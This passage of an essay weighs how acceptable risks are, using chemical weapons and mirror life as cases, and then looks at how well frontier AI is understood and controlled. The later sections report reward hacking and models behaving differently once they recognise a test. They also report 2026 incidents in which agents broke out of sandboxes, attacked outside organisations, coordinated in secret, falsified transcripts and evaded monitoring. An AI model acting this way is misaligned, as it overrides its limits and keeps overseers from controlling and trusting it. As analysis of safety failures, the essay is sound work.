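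There is little direct evidence that knowledge raises acceptance. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science were slightly more favourable towards it, with a correlation of about 0.08. In an experiment the following year, Dan Kahan and colleagues gave Americans balanced information about nanotechnology, which few of them knew much about. People divided according to their wider outlook, with those who generally trusted industry becoming more positive and those who distrusted it more worried. Overall, the information did not make people more favourable.

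In 2013, 66% of participants thought risks were about right, compared with 40% in 1978. The 2013 participants also thought science understood the risks better. This fits the idea that understanding leads to acceptance, but many of the technologies had become safer by 2013, and the two groups of participants were quite different.

A feeling of control can raise acceptance even when it is mistaken. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer described an experiment in which office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket and others were given one. Those who had chosen later asked for an average of $8.67 to sell their ticket back, compared with $1.96 for the others, although choosing a ticket did not improve its chance of winning. Langer called this effect the "illusion of control".

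Francesca Gino and colleagues found in 2011 that people overestimate their control when they have little and underestimate it when they have a lot, so the illusion of control does not always make people overconfident. How safe people feel may therefore not show how well a hazard is controlled. An operator with a reliable shutdown system might trust it too little, while a manager with no effective safeguard might feel safe.

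### Why acceptance does not settle acceptability

One cannot infer what is acceptable from what people accept without deciding which of their reasons should count. Fischhoff came to think that this was a question for public policy and that more surveys would not answer it.

People want technologies that science understands poorly to be safer or to offer more benefit. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) gives arguments for and against holding these technologies to that stricter standard. It would encourage companies to do better research and leave a margin for unpleasant surprises, but it would also discourage new technologies, including some that would turn out to be safe. He finds a similar disagreement about dread. Living in fear is a real loss, so perhaps a dreaded technology should have to offer more in return, but its owners can reply that they are not responsible for how people feel.

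The survey participants who found handguns acceptable were not speaking for people who live on a street with frequent shootings. A majority that is content with a risk also cannot consent to it on behalf of the few who bear most of it. Someone who thinks popular feeling should decide which risks are acceptable could accept all the survey results and would still face both problems.

### Britain's limits on tolerable risk

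British regulators use fixed numerical limits on risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, traces them to HSE's report on nuclear power stations, which divided risks into three regions. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever its benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. A risk below the lower limit is "broadly acceptable", and regulators do not usually ask for more precautions. A risk between the two limits is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

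| Limit | Annual chance of death | Over a longer period |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 25 over 40 years of work |
| Upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 125 over 80 years of life |
| Broadly acceptable, for both | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 12,500 over 80 years of life |

HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk in the most dangerous jobs, such as mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. The consultancy Risktec calls the figure quite lenient for oil and gas plants, most of which are well below it. Work accidents have killed about one in 250,000 British workers a year recently, so the limit is about 250 times the average. HSE set the limit for the public ten times lower than the workers' limit, which made it similar to the risk of dying on the roads at the time.

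Like Starr's benchmark, the upper limits were therefore based on risks that people already ran. HSE uses the limits only to rule out higher risks, and did not claim that the existing ones were acceptable.

Between the limits, whether a risk is acceptable depends mostly on whether those responsible have met their duty to keep reducing it. British law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained this phrase in 1949, in the case of Edwards, a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway fell on him. It held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

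Suppose a plant employs 20 people, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of dying in an explosion. That is within the limit for workers. An automatic valve would cut the risk to 1 in 20,000 and last 25 years. The expected number of deaths it would prevent is

20 × (0.0002 − 0.00005) × 25 = 0.075

If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, roughly the figure British government economists use, the valve's benefit is 0.075 × £2 million, or £150,000. The valve costs £400,000, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. But a cost 2.7 times the benefit is probably not grossly disproportionate at this level of risk, so the company would have to fit it. If the valve cost £5 million, or 33 times the benefit, the company could almost certainly refuse.

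If each worker's risk had been 1 in 500, the company would have had to reduce it or close the plant, whatever the cost. If a family living by the fence had faced the same 1 in 5,000 risk as the workers, that risk would have exceeded the limit for the public.

In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how engineers use such figures. One easy mistake is to compare each hazard with the limit separately. If a worker faces ten hazards, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing him in a year, each hazard is within the limit, but his total risk is about 1 in 200.

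The limits also apply to each person's individual risk. A technology with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone in Britain would therefore only just reach the public limit. Its expected toll would be nearly 7,000 deaths a year, but that is an average for a single event that would probably never happen and from which nobody could recover. HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people, which it considers intolerable if their chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Neither limit was meant for a hazard that could kill a whole population, which matters to anyone who wants to apply them to advanced AI.

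Some objections to a risk have little to do with its size. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* mentions that society may want to control risks that offend its sense of fairness, or threats that people do not understand, such as genetically modified organisms. HSE's framework allows for these concerns but does not quantify them.

### People accept options, not risks

Fischhoff thinks it is a mistake to look for an acceptable level of risk, because people choose between options, not risks. A driver may accept more danger to overtake a slow lorry, but may also wait until well after the bars have closed to avoid drunk drivers. Neither choice shows what level of risk the driver finds acceptable in general.

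When the US Environmental Protection Agency surveyed American agencies' standards, it could not find one level of risk that was acceptable in every case. Fischhoff thought this was to the agencies' credit. A single level would treat two people the same if a factory's fumes were equally likely to kill them, even if only one of them benefited from living nearby. One might be a middle-aged worker who chose a cheap house by the factory gate and so avoids a long commute, and the other a child whose parents couldn't afford to move when the factory arrived.

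Whether people accept a small residual risk depends on the alternatives, and builders often strongly influence which alternatives people consider. A town choosing between a chemical plant and no jobs may well accept the plant. If the town is instead choosing between that plant and an otherwise identical one that stores less gas, it may reject the original design, even though the risk of that design is the same.

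Even if there is always some safer option, this way of thinking would still let things be built, because a safer option counts only if it is good enough in other respects, including cost. The British duty to reduce risk works in a similar way, since the plant owner may reasonably leave out the £5 million valve.

### One person's risk and another's benefit

Suppose a factory would be worth £100 to each of a city's 100,000 people, or £10 million in all. Fifty households beside it would face fumes and a risk of explosion that they would each pay £20,000 to avoid, or £1 million in all. On a simple cost-benefit analysis, the factory would make the city £9 million better off, even though it would leave those 50 households much worse off.

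Economists who defend such calculations often point out that the winners could compensate the losers and still gain. In this case the city could pay each household £25,000, at a total cost of £1.25 million. But the principle does not require anyone to pay, and Fischhoff doubts that the losers would find it persuasive. People in poor districts also have reason to expect to lose next time, though defenders might tell them that they will be among the winners.

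Hansson's objection is more basic than this complaint about payment. Adding up risks and benefits to different people treats them as if they all fell on one person, who could sensibly accept a sore foot in exchange for a strong back. When they fall on different people, a net benefit gives those who are worse off no reason to agree. On this view, anyone who claims that a hazard is acceptable has to show that it is acceptable for each person exposed.

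Fischhoff reaches a similar principle, that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. An economist can reply that this would block many things that do far more good than harm. For example, a new hospital brings more ambulances, and one may hit someone who would never have needed the hospital. Compensation can resolve some of these cases. Judging policies together can resolve others, because someone who gains nothing from this hospital may gain a lot from living in a city that builds hospitals.

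### If everyone must consent

Builders often don't ask each person whether a hazard is acceptable to them, though that is the obvious way to find out. Fischhoff suggests that risk experts may have nothing to hide and see no need to discuss the risks they manage, so long as they are keeping them at acceptable levels. The matter can seem settled to people who spend their days making a plant safer, so their confidence in Control can lead them to overlook Entitlement.

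But asking everyone and requiring everyone to agree would stop almost anything. If a plant has 1,000 neighbours and each is 99% likely to agree to fair terms, the chance that all of them agree is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. Pollution that spreads through the atmosphere would give everyone on Earth a veto. Neighbours who knew that the plant depended on them could also hold out for far more than the risk was worth to them, up to the whole of its profit. And a veto can itself endanger others. Someone who blocks a vaccine factory because of its fumes leaves other people exposed to the disease.

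In reply, Fischhoff proposes representing people through their values instead of through a vote. Researchers would bring together a sample of citizens, like a jury, and help them work out which trade-offs they would accept if they could neither exploit a veto nor be coerced. Regulators would turn the results into general rules, then apply them to each technology. He compares this with compulsory purchase, in which a government takes someone's land for a road and pays what it is worth. Here the government would take a little of the person's safety and ensure that they received something of equal value in return.

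Fischhoff would also leave out unreasonable demands, such as those of a person who risks malnutrition to avoid tiny traces of pesticide. At the other extreme, a company would get no credit for satisfying people who enjoy danger. The proposal is weak because somebody has to decide who is reasonable, and because a person who would have agreed under ideal conditions has not actually agreed. Fischhoff accepts part of this criticism. He thinks people care about how a decision is made as well as what is decided, and that using analysis in place of an acceptable political process would make conflicts worse.

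Hansson responds to the consent problem by proposing that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. People then don't need to consent to each risk separately. The proposal fits traffic well, since I may endanger you a little by driving because you may endanger me in the same way and we both gain from being able to drive. Bhopal does not meet this condition, because the people in the huts around the plant got little from it and put Union Carbide's shareholders in no danger.

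A community can also decide together whether to accept a hazard. Swedish law lets a municipality veto a store for used nuclear fuel, and in 2020, after years of study and public debate, the council of Östhammar voted 38 to 7 to accept one. The decision also bound residents who opposed it and people not yet born, so not everyone exposed had consented. But the residents had far more say than the people around Stagg Field had in 1942.

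If requiring everyone's consent is too strict and requiring only a net benefit overall is too lax, Entitlement needs a standard in between: the people exposed get a fair share of the benefits, a real chance to refuse or change the terms, and someone to complain to when things go wrong. People will disagree about how much of each is enough, but a builder who can show none of them has not established the premise, even if the machine works well.

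### Chemical weapons

Nerve agents such as sarin are a clear counterexample to the strong claim that a hazard is acceptable if its builders understand it. They block the enzyme that switches off the signals from nerves to muscles, so the muscles seize up and the victim cannot breathe. Chemists have known this for decades, well enough to make antidotes. Military chemists also know what dose is lethal and how the vapour spreads.

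Nearly every country has nonetheless given up chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states. In July 2023, the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared. Some governments have cheated, and the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin in 2013. But governments that use chemical weapons now usually deny it, which suggests they don't expect anyone to accept the weapons.

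Poison gas drifts, and at Loos in 1915 some of Britain's own chlorine blew back over its troops. A defender of the strong claim could therefore say that the armies using gas lacked control over it. But later weapons were easier to control. In the 1980s the United States made shells that kept two less dangerous chemicals apart until the shell was in flight, which made them much safer for the soldiers who stored and fired them but no safer for the people they were meant to hit.

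Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War. Factories now make it in large quantities for plastics, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows because it bans toxic chemicals according to their intended use. Chemists understand phosgene equally well in a factory and in a shell, but the two uses differ in who benefits, who gets hurt and whether the harm is intended.

A second reply is that people have offered understanding as a defence only of useful things that might go wrong, never of weapons. This is a fair description of how people use the argument, but anyone who makes this reply concedes that the argument also depends on benefits and intentions. Understanding alone therefore does not make the useful things acceptable.

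Nerve agents are also some evidence against the weak claim that understanding a hazard helps. The German chemist Gerhard Schrader found the first in 1936 while looking for insecticides, and later chemists used what they learned about how these compounds kill to make deadlier ones. The same knowledge also led to antidotes. Understanding helps people do what they are trying to do, so it makes others safer only if the people who have it want that.

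### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made mirror versions of some parts, and a few laboratories hoped to build a whole mirror cell.

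In December 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) advised in *Science* against creating mirror organisms and published a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds.

The argument about mirror bacteria starts from well-established biology. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and might fail to detect a mirror bacterium until it had multiplied out of control. Most of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would be unable to attack it. Many nutrients would have the wrong handedness for it, but it could live on some that have no handedness. If it escaped, it might infect people, animals and plants, and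 nobody would have a way to remove it.

Mirror life is a weaker counterexample to the strong claim than nerve gas, because nobody fully understands it. Mirror bacteria have never existed, so their behaviour can only be predicted. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, on the news site kz24.news, reports that British government advisers have pointed to uncertainty about the effects of mirror molecules, which might help a bacterium escape the immune system but might also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. A defender of the strong claim can say that builders who fully understood mirror life might find it safe.

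The experts in this case wanted to stop after learning more about the technology, which counts against the common assumption that experts grow more comfortable with a technology as they learn about it. They also had the most to lose by speaking up, which makes their warning more credible than one from a rival field.

Experimenting in containment and then relaxing the rules worked for recombinant DNA, but this approach looks much riskier for mirror life. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a 2026 report by the research institute RAND, which warns that containment may become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. A careful team could make its mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but it would also show others how to build one, and they could leave out the safeguard. Among the reasons someone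 might go ahead, RAND lists believing that the risks can be controlled, not believing in the danger, and hoping for a controllable weapon.

As of autumn 2026, mirror life does not exist. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make it in ten to 30 years. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, has said that nearly everyone agrees it is a "very, very bad idea", but *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. Some scientists want a ban or heavy restrictions, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). The United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisers have also warned about it, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss what to do, kz24.news reports.

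Part of the difficulty is deciding what to restrict. Individual mirror molecules are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and hardly anyone wants to ban them. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor. For now, much depends on laboratories and funders choosing to hold back.

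Fischhoff's point about options makes the choice not to create mirror bacteria easier to defend. The alternative is to go on making mirror molecules by chemistry, which keeps much of the medical benefit without creating anything that can reproduce. Some patients may lose out, since a mirror cell might one day make such drugs more cheaply, and nobody has asked them. But other research could still compensate them, and a later generation that knew more could reverse the decision, whereas an escape of mirror bacteria could be neither compensated for nor reversed.

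## How well advanced AI is understood and controlled

Unlike mirror bacteria, frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) already exists. Several companies have built such models and run them while still finding out what they can do. In July 2026 two of these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. Neither company had intended or predicted this.

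### Training instead of design

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A computer sets the weights during training. It shows the network a piece of text, compares the network's guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. It repeats this over trillions of words, and nobody chooses the weights one by one. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a statement of research priorities by AI scientists from 11 countries, defines a model as a program "often automatically created by learning from data".

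A later stage, reinforcement learning, gives the model tasks and scores its attempts. The weights then change to make behaviour that scored well more likely. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring rule, but not the behaviour that scores well. In an early example, a program learning to play a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting the same targets and never finished the race. Researchers call this "reward hacking".

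AI developers know the training procedure in full detail, but they can't say what most of a model's weights do, whereas bridge designers can say what each beam is for. AI developers are more like dog breeders, who can produce a good sheepdog without knowing how its brain works.

### What researchers can read inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained model. While a model runs, its weights produce intermediate numbers called activations, and researchers look for patterns in these that correspond to ideas or steps of reasoning. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its models named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A pattern for "Texas" appeared first and led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". Their explanation correctly predicted the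 effect of a change, so it amounts to causal understanding of one small piece of behaviour. The researchers said their method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Christina Lu, Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied the general character of language models. They had three openly available models play 275 roles, recorded the average activations for each role, and found the direction in which the roles differed most. Roles such as consultant lay at one end, close to the models' usual helpful manner, and roles such as ghost lay at the other. In some long conversations, including ones with distressed users, the activations drifted away from the helpful end, and harmful answers became more likely. Keeping the activations within their normal range roughly halved the harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them, without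 making the models noticeably less capable.

That is a gain in control, but about half of the harmful answers remained, and the models were smaller than frontier models. Fermi also described a complicated object with a single number, its effective radius, but he had a theory of how his readings would change with that number. No comparable theory predicts how a model at a given point on this axis will handle an unfamiliar task.

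Developers therefore rely heavily on a simpler source, the "chain of thought" that a model writes while working through a problem. It is easy to read and often revealing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent, a model working through many steps on its own, that called its attack "arguably unauthorized" and continued. But the chain of thought need not include everything that produced the model's behaviour.

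### Predicting what a new model can do

Developers can accurately predict a model's "loss", a measure of how badly it guesses the next word, which falls smoothly as they use more computing power. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes forecasting that model's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But loss is an average over all sorts of text, so a lower loss means a better model but does not show which new tasks it can do, just as a falling national death rate does not show which disease has become rarer.

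Forecasting particular abilities and harms is much harder. Song and colleagues describe quantitative risk assessment for AI as an open area of research and note that standard tests miss much of the complexity of the real world. Developers mostly learn what a model can do by testing it after building it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that a model undergoes safety testing before release because "we don't yet know what it is capable of".

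Measuring as you go, as Fermi did, is a respectable method. AI developers can test a model at intervals during training, so they are better placed than the designers of Castle Bravo, but they still have to know what to test for. After the events of July, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", where "misalignment" means behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

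Explanations after the event are also incomplete. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI was not sure of the cause but thought the behaviour might come from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, which would mean that a safety measure had produced a new hazard.

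### When a model recognises a test

A model's good behaviour in tests is a track record, which is useful only if later situations resemble the tests. A model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use may behave differently when it is not being tested.

AI models can often distinguish tests from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into the two groups. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, and people about 92%. The same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated audits. When researchers suppressed some of the internal patterns linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

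The effect on the rule of three is easy to work out. Suppose a model recognises a share r of tests and always behaves well in those. When it takes a situation to be real, it misbehaves with probability f. Testers then see misbehaviour at a rate of (1 − r)f. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on that rate is 3/n, so

f ≤ 3 / ((1 − r)n)

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure and recognises none of them as tests, the upper bound on f is 1 in 1,000. The bound rises to 1 in 100 if the model recognises 90% of the tests, and to 1 in 10 if it recognises 99%. Testers usually don't know r, the share of tests the model recognises, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Fermi didn't have this problem, because neutrons behave the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them.

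A model that mistakes a real situation for a test can also be dangerous. Anthropic told its models that a hacking exercise was a simulation without internet access, but they could in fact reach the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, correctly reasoned that publishing a malicious program would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that the setting was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, and published the program. To predict what a model will do, testers therefore need to know what situation it believes it is in.

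### Three reports of crossed limits

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published accounts of AI agents that acted outside their tests. AISI's account appeared in its *Incident Report*. All three organisations had switched off some of the usual safeguards to find out what the models could do at their most capable.

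| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended limit | No internet access, no contact between agents | No internet access | Solve the set task, with internet access |
| Outsiders affected | Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July, and some others | Three organisations, from April | Users of a public software site, 25 to 28 July |
| How staff found out | Security alert on 19 July | Review of old records on 23 and 24 July | Security alert on 28 July |
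| Delay before discovery | About eight days from the Hugging Face breach | Up to three months or so | Up to three days |
| First response | Began stopping tests the same day, containment the next | Stopped all hacking tests on the first day of the review | Stopped all runs within an hour |

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, while trying to get a good score on a hard test. The delay was longer than the table suggests, because in late May one of OpenAI's teams had already seen an agent using a message board the agents had made, as well as forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI removed the compromised system, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents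 had a new message board by the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

Sensors picked up part of the problem about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not understand what it meant. Hugging Face itself noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, and realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

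Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% soon took part. Others declined, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

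This was a common-cause failure. If the agents had been as isolated as OpenAI intended, they could not have learned from one another's misbehaviour. Once they could communicate, a discovery by any of them was available to all. The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Unlike the water in a hot-water tank, which cannot alter the thermometer, these agents could sometimes alter the record of what they had done.

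The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at a single week, and let the company remove non-public information. They say they have disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

OpenAI says its current monitors, which read agents' chains of thought, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but these monitors were not running on the tests. The claim is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so detecting this failure is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch the next one. OpenAI also found that the agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when given the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, so the public versions of these models were probably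 much safer than the ones in the tests.

Anthropic looked for similar cases after OpenAI's disclosure. In 141,006 test runs where a model might have reached the internet, it found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation, or about 1 in 23,500. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because a misunderstanding with a testing contractor had left the internet connection open and the models had been told they had no internet access.

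That is fair, but in all four runs that affected one company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 talked itself out of the same conclusion, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign that more advanced models behave better, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The pattern looks weaker in light of a fourth incident, disclosed by September and described by Hindustan Times. An early version of Opus 4.6, an older model than Opus 4.7, tried to abort its task, failed, and then read a user's personal information.

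AISI's figures also give some reason to doubt steady improvement. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). In the worst case, an agent invented identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public project, but the volunteer refused.

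These percentages don't measure how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents used what earlier agents had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI had allowed internet access and had not told the agents to leave other people alone, because it had not thought this necessary. It could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real. Even so, AISI wrote that the agents' behaviour went further than it had expected.

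### Incidents since the summer

AI agents from Trajectory Labs, a research company, probed the website of Epoch AI, which studies progress in AI. The company had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that about 40 agents took part on 20 October, and that Epoch later logged 36,411 requests in three hours to a decoy it had set up. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

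Nobody has a reliable count of such events:

- METR has documented 44 incidents involving major developers' agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.
- California sued OpenAI on 16 November and alleges at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that OpenAI rejects the accusations as the state presents them and says the whole industry faces such risks.
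- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August.
- Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

The events in these totals range from serious breaches to ones that may prove harmless, and companies began looking much harder for them after July. The totals show that the three summer reports were not isolated cases, but they don't show whether agents are misbehaving more often per hour of use.

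### The pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

Some controls worked. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack by 25 July, and the agents did not prevent the shutdown. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported a wider halt in August, which covered reinforcement learning on models intended for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run. Later that month, OpenAI said that many tests and training jobs for its next model, Astra, would stay paused until they met stricter security rules.

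Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that most of the training had resumed when Anthropic announced the pauses, but some high-risk parts still awaited review. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company used the time to add live monitoring and strengthen its test environments, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

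The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got round a restriction on internet access, and that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other work with its most capable models. This time OpenAI itself noticed what its agent had done and acted within days. About a week later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

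The shelved release is the best evidence for existing controls, because testing revealed a fault before the public had the model and the company gave up the launch. Most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong. They show that developers can still switch off their models once they know of a problem, but finding out in time was harder. OpenAI took about a day to begin containing its agents after the alert of 19 July, but by then they had been reaching the internet for 11 days and had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters, which the company had to rebuild. Staff found and shut down another version from the same family of models on 29 July.

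OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In July, more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of the first message. A half-hour response would probably have been fast enough then, if the alert had sounded at the start and staff had taken it seriously. Faster or more secretive agents would leave staff less time to respond.

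### Yudkowsky and Soares: far short of Fermi

Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI models as grown rather than built. In their web supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they say nobody can model AI "even a fraction as well as Fermi understood nuclear chain reactions". They imagine people stacking uranium in Chicago without anyone like Fermi. A sceptic in the story sees no reason to stop, because scientists disagree about how large a pile would be dangerous. His opponent replies that the disagreement is the reason to stop, since it shows they don't yet know what they are doing.

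Events in 2026 support them on understanding. Fermi predicted how the whole pile would behave before each step, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic learned what their agents had done days or months later, and then worked out why by reading the records. Interpretability researchers have successfully predicted small parts of a model's behaviour, but have made no forecasts comparable to Fermi's.

Yudkowsky and Soares's larger conclusion, that continuing on the present course will probably kill everyone, also requires that AI become far more capable, that it pursue ends people do not want, and that nobody be able to stop it. In July the agents were trying to get a high test score, and OpenAI shut them down. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a nuclear pile below criticality also settles down each time somebody adds a brick, so success in stopping weak systems is little evidence that strong ones can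 be stopped. This is a good answer, but it makes their forecast hard to test in advance. The comparison is also weaker here, because physicists had a theory showing that a critical size existed, and nobody has an equally firm theory of when, or whether, AI would pass beyond control.

Some people close to the work share part of their worry. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote this year that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

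### Developers who rate the present risk low

A company can believe that future AI may be extremely dangerous and still rate its current models as fairly safe. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might cause a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work or escaping their control. The company judged the risk very low but not negligible, and METR, which reviewed the report, agreed. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

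Its main grounds in 2025 were that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not carry out complex sabotage without being caught. Monitoring and other safeguards added protection. If these grounds were independent, all of them would have to fail before a catastrophe became likely.

The incidents weaken each ground to a different degree. The first ground still has some support, because Anthropic saw no sign in its three cases of a model pursuing a goal of its own. But agents without such a goal can still do serious damage if they are stuck on a task and keep trying. The second ground is now a weak general reassurance about frontier models, since agents went unnoticed for days or months. Monitoring was missing from the same tests in which OpenAI and Anthropic had removed other protections, so those safeguards were not independent.

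None of this refutes a rating of very low risk for a particular model, because the rating was about catastrophe and the incidents killed nobody. But most of the evidence for such ratings comes from tests and audits before release, and Anthropic has said that these missed a serious problem. As with the shuttle managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, a reader has to add the chance that the reasoning behind the rating is wrong. Anthropic gives some reason to do so when it calls the field "unsettled science" and says that monitoring becomes harder as models advance.

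### Narayanan and Kapoor: AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that better models take decades to spread through the economy after they are invented, because companies have to reorganise their work and are cautious where mistakes have serious consequences. They think people can control AI without understanding everything inside it, with familiar methods such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They give priority to resilience, the ability of a society to absorb harm and recover, because nobody can foresee every misuse or accident.

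Defences built for human attackers also worked against AI in several of the 2026 incidents. Hugging Face detected an attack without knowing who was behind it. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, which automatically removed it after about an hour, though 15 computers had already run it. A cautious volunteer stopped the worst of the attempts that AISI found.

Other facts fit their account less well. They argue that a system would have to perform reliably in less important settings before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions. But OpenAI's agents reached another company's live systems without being given access, during a test, when no product was on sale and no customer relied on them. Slow adoption protects people less if a model can do harm before anyone has adopted it.

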